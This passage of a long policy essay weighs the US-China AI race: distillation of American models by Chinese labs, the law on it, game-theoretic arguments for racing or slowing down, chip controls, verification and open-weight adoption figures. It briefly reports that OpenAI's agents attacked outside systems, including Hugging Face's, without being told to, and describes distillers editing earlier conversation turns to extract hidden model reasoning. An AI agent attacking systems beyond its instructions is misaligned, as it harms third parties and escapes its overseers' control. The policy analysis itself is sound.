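An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distilled text is only a small part of what a frontier model learns from. If an average answer had 1,000 tokens, the 45 million exchanges Anthropic reported would contain 45 billion tokens, about half a per cent of the nine trillion in Olmo 3's pool of text. The answers could still have been important, because developers use such examples late in training, when a small number of good ones can change a model's abilities considerably.

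What happened after distillation became harder is better evidence. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but delayed it. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American labs' improved safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But that same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size because of a new design. One anonymous account and one company's claim about its own product are not conclusive, but they are consistent with the view that distillation is important and that Chinese labs can also make progress by other means.

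### What the law covers

Distillation as a technique is legal. A customer who distills OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to build a competitor breaks that company's terms, so the company can close the account and sue for breach of contract. It is much less clear what other legal claims the company has.

Copyright law does little to prevent distillation. U.S. copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, and the Copyright Office holds that writing a prompt is not usually enough to make someone the author of the model's answer. OpenAI also assigns its customers whatever rights it has in the output. A distiller who copies an answer therefore probably infringes nobody's copyright and may never need to argue fair use.

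Trade-secret law is more promising for the labs, but uncertain. It allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) but forbids getting secrets by misrepresentation. A distiller can argue that an answer sent to any paying customer is not a secret. The lab can reply that the distiller lied about who it was, and that the secret is the model's hidden reasoning or millions of answers taken together. In 2020 an appeals court gave that reply some support when it held that a company might have misappropriated a trade secret by using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

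Computer-fraud law may apply when someone uses false details to get past a login. But the White House considers both this law and trade-secret law inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

Sanctions would not require a win in court. In June Osmonbekov (2026) noted that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. The Commerce Department could put the accused companies on its Entity List, which would restrict what American firms may sell them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that the department had not done so by mid-October. By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging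 the government to pass it.

### If scraping is fair, why is distillation theft?

The same AI companies face lawsuits from writers and artists for training on work they did not license. Their critics suspect a double standard:

1. A developer may train on other people's public writing without permission.
2. Training on a model's answers is the same kind of learning.
3. No difference between the two makes distillation theft.

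Therefore, a lab that claims the right to train on public writing cannot call distillation theft.

The argument is a problem only for people who defend scraping but condemn distillation. Novelists who are suing AI companies can consistently condemn both because they reject premise 1, and someone who wants all learning to be free can consistently accept both.

Premise 2 is largely true. OpenAI defends its own training by arguing that its models learn patterns from works without replicating them, and a Chinese developer that trains on GPT-5's answers can make the same argument. Distillation is more efficient than scraping, but that does not make it stealing. A distiller can request ten thousand solutions to exactly the kind of problem its model gets wrong, whereas a scraper has to take what people have written.

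Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3. One proposed difference is that a distiller with an account has agreed not to build a competitor, whereas a scraper has often agreed to nothing. Paying for the answers doesn't cancel the distiller's promise. But many websites also forbid scraping in their terms, and others refuse crawlers through robots.txt. A lab can argue that only an accepted agreement is binding, but it is then relying on writers on the open web having no login page where they could demand one.

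Fake accounts are a better reason to treat the cases differently. Lying to a supplier is wrong whatever one thinks about training on others' work, and most scraping doesn't require it. Judge Alsup made a similar distinction in the Anthropic case between training on books and pirating them. By that standard, a lab can object to a rival using fake accounts to get its model's answers without objecting to the rival training on them. AI companies that downloaded pirated books were wrong by the same standard.

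The scale of the distillation is the labs' weakest argument. By any plausible count, sixteen million exchanges is far less text than American labs have scraped from the web, though it is a lot for one supplier to lose.

The labs can also point out that Kimi K3 does the same jobs as Claude and competes for the same customers, while a chatbot rarely replaces a particular novel. This argument resembles the Third Circuit's reasoning against Ross, which had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. It distinguishes K3 from most scraping, but not all, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news can compete with the newspapers it learned from. A lab that tells novelists they must accept competition from books that copy none of their sentences will also struggle to explain why K3's competition is unfair, if K3 doesn't repeat Claude's answers.

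Anthropic also worries that distillation helps an authoritarian state build models close to the best American ones with fewer chips. If that is right, the US government has a reason to intervene. But that reason would be just as strong if Moonshot had bought every answer openly with Anthropic's consent, so it doesn't show that learning from the answers is theft. It also doesn't apply to an American or European startup that distils Claude.

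So the labs can complain about fraud and broken agreements without contradicting themselves. But if they called the learning itself theft, they would have to give up much of their defence against the writers.

### Targeted measures and broad ones

In the letter that Nvidia published, the signatories oppose sweeping restrictions on distillation and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. Anthropic endorses the phrase about frameworks. But the signatories do not define "unlawful", which is the disputed point, and they propose no specific measure. Anthropic considers large-scale extraction that breaches its terms illicit and wants government policies to deter it. The two sides could therefore still disagree about almost any bill.

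Anthropic also has technical defences. It looks for repetitive requests across linked accounts, shares warning signs with other labs and checks some customers more strictly. In October it restricted editing of earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning. But it often identifies an account only after much of the distillation has happened, which is why Amodei calls enforcement "challenging", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

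The three agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, without telling them. SecureWorld warns that a provider could mistake a heavy business user for a distiller, and that honest customers may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) described a wider trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use.

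Supporters of open models are more worried about new laws. They told Axios that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could in practice restrict open-weight models, including those that developers built independently. A developer might struggle to prove that it hadn't distilled ChatGPT or Claude, because the web now contains so much of their text that a model trained on ordinary web pages can pick up their habits. Researchers in many countries have also trained small models on R1's answers, as its licence allows. If a law treated R1 as stolen, they would need to know whether their own models counted as stolen too.

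According to 何, critics of the House bill similarly object that its definition of distillation relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that each company writes for itself and can change at any time. The bill would also create a public list of offenders, and the critics fear that the government would rely on AI companies' accusations without checking them independently. They want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the law to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. Their definition would cover the campaigns Anthropic described, if its account is accurate, but not a university that trains on R1.

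A milder bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Such guidance poses little danger to independent developers, but companies could ignore it without penalty.

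## The argument that slowing down means losing to China

OpenAI has cited the rivalry with China to defend training on copyrighted text, and David Sacks has cited it to oppose a federal testing agency. The argument can be used against almost any rule that might delay an American developer. It is also close to official policy. The Trump administration titled its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) *Winning the Race* and wrote that the United States must "innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In September 2026, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

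Some people who want AI to slow down share the fear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. The argument looks simple, but it conceals several premises, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out. In full, it runs:

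1. Regulation or deliberate pacing would slow American developers.
2. China would not slow down in return.
3. China is close enough behind to take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would do grave and lasting harm.
5. That harm outweighs whatever safety the slowdown would buy.

Therefore, the United States should not slow down.

### Which rules slow developers down

Some rules delay labs much more than others. An evaluator who works inside a lab and reads its records causes very little delay. A test before release can take weeks or months, but the lab can train its next model in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Holding a model back for two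 months may cost a company sales, but it doesn't require anyone to stop research. A limit on the research itself would slow a lab directly, which is the purpose of pacing.

Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, although the assessors look mainly for politically forbidden content. American companies would therefore not be the only ones tested before release if the United States required it.

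The premise is strongest when a company slows down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. The labs that want to slow down therefore ask for rules that also bind their competitors.

### Whether China would keep going

China's first reactions to the idea were hostile. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the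 American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

These are objections to a plan under which both countries slow down and only one faces tighter restrictions. They leave open whether China would accept an equal slowdown, and the two governments have at least started talking. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported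 that no written statement released after the talks included this. So far China has not promised any slowdown.

Chinese labs might slow down somewhat if American labs did, even without promising to. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, and thinks it would be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models. If they depend that much on distillation, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. Chinese labs also do their own research, so they would not stop when the Americans did. But people who attribute most of China's progress to copying cannot also assume that this progress would continue at full speed if American labs slowed down.

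### A gap of about six months

Last summer the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the gap by testing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months.

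CAISI calculated these figures from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. The individual scores vary much more than you would expect from the overall figure.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
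| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 appears to match the other three models on the science questions, where all four score near the top, but it scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 on the two hardest tests in the table. PortBench is also private, so developers could not have trained on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in a software test of its own, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

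Public releases can understate the gap, because American labs don't release everything they have. Anthropic's partners had had access to Mythos Preview for two months when GLM-5.2 came out, and Mythos Preview scored far higher on ExploitBench. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and Taboga judged it close to the frontier. Chhabra says Anthropic's estimate of six to nine months has changed little as new Chinese models have appeared. That is a company's estimate, not a published measurement, but it is close to CAISI's.

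A lead of that size would disappear if American labs stopped for a year and Chinese labs kept going. It would last longer if the American labs only slowed down. If the lead is eight months and American labs go at half speed while Chinese labs keep their pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 16 months.

### Chip controls as an alternative to racing

A country can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Developers need these chips to train models and run them for customers. China cannot easily make its own, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines and does not sell them to China. If the controls hold Chinese labs back, American labs can spend more time on safety without losing their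 lead.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. It cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic thinks the US lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if Washington also acts against distillation.

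Anthropic says the controls have been weakened by smuggling, the rental of data centres outside China and gaps in the rules on older chipmaking machines. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. The MATCH Act is meant to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.

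But after almost four years of controls, the gap was still only about six months. Anthropic replies that the gap would have been smaller without them, and cites Chinese executives who say the shortage of chips is their main constraint. This is good evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese labs, but it doesn't show that stricter ones would double or triple the lead. Some critics expect controls to push China into building a better chip industry of its own. Anthropic sees little evidence of this so far, though such an industry would take many years to build.

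Both sides have a commercial interest in the controls, which reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's competitors. The administration has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But someone who opposes a safety test because it might delay the United States by a few weeks should worry more about selling China the chips it lacks.

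### What a Chinese lead would do

Anthropic fears that AI could let authoritarian governments watch and punish their citizens without the large numbers of people this has always required. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a vast scale. The Chinese military buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

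Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, warned on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated the world's supply of AI, its models would carry the Communist Party's outlook with them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this argument furthest in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to automate research and then factory work, so that the leading country could grow its economy by tens of per cent a year and build billions of drones. He concedes that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow this down. But he thinks much smaller advances would give a country a decisive military advantage, and points to the Gulf War of 1991, when a lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years in military technology produced a very one-sided victory.

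Bauschard objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. A better model does not by itself provide the minerals, engineers and supply chains that drones require. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American systems in ways the United States could not detect or repair.

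A Chinese model like Mythos would have passed that test for a while. Anthropic reports that with Mythos's help, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had such a model first could have used those bugs before anyone fixed them, so an attacker can do serious damage with a lead of only a few months. It is less clear why the damage would last. The United States has led by about half a year without gaining any power to dictate to China, and a Chinese lead of the same size would not obviously give China more.

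The usual answer is that AI will soon speed up its own development, so the next small lead will grow instead of fading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", enough for one power to dominate the world. *2028* relies partly on this idea, since Anthropic expects the outcome to depend on the next two years. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions that assumption and notes that Amodei published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. AI has advanced quickly enough since then that his timetable deserves to be taken seriously, but nobody has yet shown that a lead of a few months would grow into lasting control.

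Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warnings that AI might escape human control and his assumption, when he writes about China, that AI will obey the Chinese government. Amodei can answer that he fears both possibilities, and he does warn that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American ones try to prevent. But the more likely it is that nobody can control the most powerful systems, the less a country gains by building them first.

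One of the harms can occur whichever country leads in AI. China's government can already use near-frontier Chinese models to censor and spy on its own citizens, and it could still do so if American models were two years ahead. A stronger American position might limit the export of such systems, but it would not stop their use in Xinjiang.

### A game for two countries

The choice between racing and slowing down depends on how bad losing would be compared with the dangers of racing. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this.

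Two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. If they make the same choice, neither gains on the other, and each gets 5 points. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each country that races also adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses L points, so each country's expected result falls by 0.1L if one races and by 0.2L if both do.

If China slows, the United States gets 5 by slowing too and 8 − 0.1L by racing, so racing is better when L is below 30. If China races, the United States gets 1 − 0.1L by slowing and 5 − 0.2L by racing, so racing is better when L is below 40. The same holds for China. The table shows the results for three values of L.

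| Cost of disaster (L) | Each, if both slow | Each, if both race | Lone racer | Country that slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| 35 | 5 | −2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 50 | 5 | −5 | 3 | −4 |

When L is 20, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for every value of L between 0 and 30.

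When L is 50, slowing is better whatever the other country does, because adding another 10% chance of disaster is worse than falling behind. The same is true whenever L is above 40.

When L is between 30 and 40, each country does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on how much each trusts the other to slow down. At L = 35, slowing down is the better choice if a country thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 80% at L = 32 and falls to 20% at L = 38.

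Much of the dispute is about L and trust. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely or mild will race and regard calls for restraint as naive. Someone who expects a disaster to kill most people will want to slow down even if China doesn't. Many people in the labs seem to fall between these positions. In a comment on the July petition, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition "a deadly race" but added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The probability of disaster matters as much as L. If each racer added a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%, the thresholds would rise from 30 and 40 to 300 and 400.

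The countries may also disagree about L. If the United States believes it is 50 and China believes it is 20, the United States slows and China races, which is the outcome opponents of pacing fear. Such a disagreement would give American officials a reason to share evidence of danger with their Chinese counterparts, because the United States benefits if China takes the risk more seriously.

Chip controls can also change which choice is better for the United States. Suppose they prevent a racing China from pulling far ahead, so that the United States gets 4 instead of 1 when it slows alone. If China races, slowing is then the better American choice when L is above 10, rather than above 40. This is the argument for using controls to reduce what the United States would lose by slowing alone.

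### How a lead affects caution

Countries also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its safety level is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the highest result wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

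Hostility matters because a team that hates its rival would rather risk disaster than let the rival win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give a team 1 point for winning safely and nothing for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus e, where e measures hostility. When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d, the leader can afford a safety level of:

$s = d / e$ (up to a maximum of 1)

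With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If hostility falls to 0.5, the rival is less willing to take risks to overtake the leader. The leader can then double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The formula supports Anthropic's view that a close race makes labs careless, since a bigger lead allows more caution. But it also supports critics who worry about hostility. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and raised hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would still be 0.6. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more teams can make a disaster more likely. So can better information about rivals' capabilities, because a team that discovers a close competitor has a reason to take fewer precautions.

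The model leaves out a great deal, including agreements between the teams. It also assumes that the leader will use its lead to improve safety if it can do so without being overtaken, but a company may prefer to use that lead to win customers.

### The labs ask to slow down

By 2026 many people who build frontier models wanted governments to make slowing down possible. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition, lab employees said that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they wanted the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate one. Besides Pachocki and Amodei, the signatories included Meta AI's chief scientist and a senior executive at Google DeepMind.

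On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without being told to. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

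His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law may forbid some agreements between rivals.
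- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, also responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

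Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Congress was too divided to act, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

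On 29 September, however, Trump brought the heads of the industry to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light. The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

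The Accord adopts something like Amodei's first step and leaves out the other two. Companies can satisfy it while developing AI as fast as they like. It avoids the argument about China because outside audits need not reduce the United States' lead.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considered a complete stop to development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said in December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

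Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" in which to make AI safer, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Anthropic puts that lead at six to nine months. To gain a year or more, democracies would have to extend their lead through chip controls or action against distillation, or reach an agreement with China to slow down too. Trying to extend the lead may make an agreement harder to reach.

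### Critics from both sides

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win in AI: supplying the open model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. If the owner of a model must be able to withdraw it when something goes wrong, American companies could not publish weights, and developers in poorer countries would build on Chinese models.

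He is right about such a duty, but embedded evaluators and limits on automated research do not require one, and a company could accept both and still publish its weights. Amodei's condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead partly answers the second complaint, but nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and a government that misjudged it might find out too late.

Other critics think Amodei concedes too much to the idea of a race. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could cause a conflict. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, says that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attacks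 the belief that whichever country first builds AI as capable as people will win everything. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*, complains that Amodei denies wanting an AI cold war while promoting one.

Some companies have profited from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promoted the idea to officials, and reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI a $249 million defence deal. A slowdown would also serve some companies, since the leader in a race benefits if everyone agrees to keep their positions. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should set its own pace. These interests are a reason to prefer limits that governments set and outsiders check.

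Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger measures, thinks Amodei underestimates the danger. He believes Anthropic's effort to lead by example on safety also pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that the company's own standards are still far too low. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### Checking that the other side has slowed

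If each country could see whether the other was slowing down, and respond if the other sped up again, each would effectively be choosing between slowing together and racing together. In the game, each side gets 5 if both slow down and 5 − 0.2L if both race, so a reliable agreement is better for both whenever L is above zero. The countries would not need to trust each other or agree on how bad a disaster would be.

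Inspection can deter cheating without catching all of it. If L = 20 and a country that discovers cheating goes back to racing in time to keep up, a cheat gets 6 if the other side misses it and 1 if the other side notices, compared with 5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. At L = 10, the inspectors would need to catch at least half of all cheating, because a country that fears a disaster less has more to gain by racing. Real inspectors would also have to act quickly, since a lead of a few months could be gone before they finished their report.

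Inspectors could count chips and data centres fairly well, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and a large data centre uses enough electricity to be noticeable from outside. However, they would miss smuggled chips. It is also much harder to tell what the chips are doing. AI systems that conduct research run in the same data centres as those that answer customers' questions, and the two can look alike from outside. A lab could also improve a model with a new method that uses no extra chips.

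Embedded evaluators could see much of this in American labs, but China would have to admit similar inspectors, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept each other's inspectors under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with each side stationing them outside one of the other's missile factories. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends drawing on such precedents to design checks that work between rivals, and calls for the United Nations to start negotiations before the next major advance in AI. But missiles are much easier to count than research projects, and those inspectors did not need to read the other side's most valuable software.

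The finding about information in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests limiting what inspectors report. If inspectors confirmed only that a lab was keeping to the agreed limits, they could build trust without telling its rivals exactly how close those rivals were to overtaking it. The much more modest US–China hotline lets the two governments report incidents, but neither can use it to check how fast the other is building AI.

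## Whether open release helps a country lead

When an American company publishes a model's weights, China's army can download them too. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 into a chatbot for military use. Meta replied that its licence forbade this, but the company could not take the weights back. Yet many of the investors and officials who most want to beat China also want American companies to publish more weights. a16z quotes David Sacks as saying that to win the AI race "we have to win in open source too".

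These views are compatible if a country can lead either because its developers have the most capable model or because developers elsewhere build on its models. The United States leads in the first sense by about six months, and China leads in the second on most measures.

If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, Chinese labs could fine-tune it the same day and distil it without fake accounts. They would still need chips to run it at scale, but the American lead in models would disappear until the next release. American companies have mostly published models weaker than China's own, which gives away much less. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes that the open-weight models of Meta, Google and Nvidia trail Chinese ones in tests of coding and general ability. The objection that openness helps China is therefore strong against publishing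 frontier models, but fairly weak against the American releases of the past two years.

Some Chinese developers reason in a similar way. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The engineer's argument was that few countries or groups have enough computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. The argument would no longer hold for any country whose open models became the best in the world.

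### Counting who uses Chinese models

The fullest data on adoption come from Hugging Face, where *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Chinese models had moved ahead only in the summer of 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without it, China's total would be about 208 million, far below the American total. China's lead in downloads therefore comes mostly from one company, which has kept at least one of its flagship models, Qwen 3 Max, closed.

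Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. But a cloud company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the count. Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

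The ranking changes when Lambert and Brand group models by size. The table shows the most downloaded model in each size class on 23 May 2026.

| Billions of weights | Most downloaded model | Country | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | China | 207 |
| 7–9 | Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 152 |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | United States | 68 |
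| 50–100 | Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 22 |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | United States | 38 |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 25 |

American models are the most downloaded in four of the seven classes. The two Llama models date from 2024, so they had longer to collect downloads, but OpenAI's gpt-oss models were less than a year old, and the larger one had more than six times as many downloads as the next model in its class. In the largest class, eight of the ten most downloaded models are Chinese.

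Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models that people adapted from other models and uploaded. This comes closer to measuring whose models others build on. Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The count gives a student's experiment the same weight as a commercial product, and it misses the models that companies adapt but don't upload.

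The third measure is traffic on OpenRouter. Among the ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures exclude closed models.

a16z uses a broader comparison when it writes that Chinese open models reached as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. The study behind this claim counted tokens on OpenRouter alone, which handles only a tiny part of the market. The 30% is also a peak, and the average over the year was about 13%.

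a16z's most striking number is that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It matches an estimate that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, gave *The Economist* in August 2025. Casado was talking about startups that came to a16z for money, and thought there was an 80% chance that one using open models was using a Chinese one. If that is where the number comes from, it is one investor's impression of the companies he meets. It also leaves out startups that use only closed models, so it does not mean that 80% of AI developers depend on China.

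These measures each have different faults, but they all support the same conclusion. Developers who want an open model now usually start with a Chinese one, especially if they want a very small or very large model. The data don't show that most businesses do this, and closed American models still dominate Vercel's ranking by number of teams.

### How long such a lead lasts

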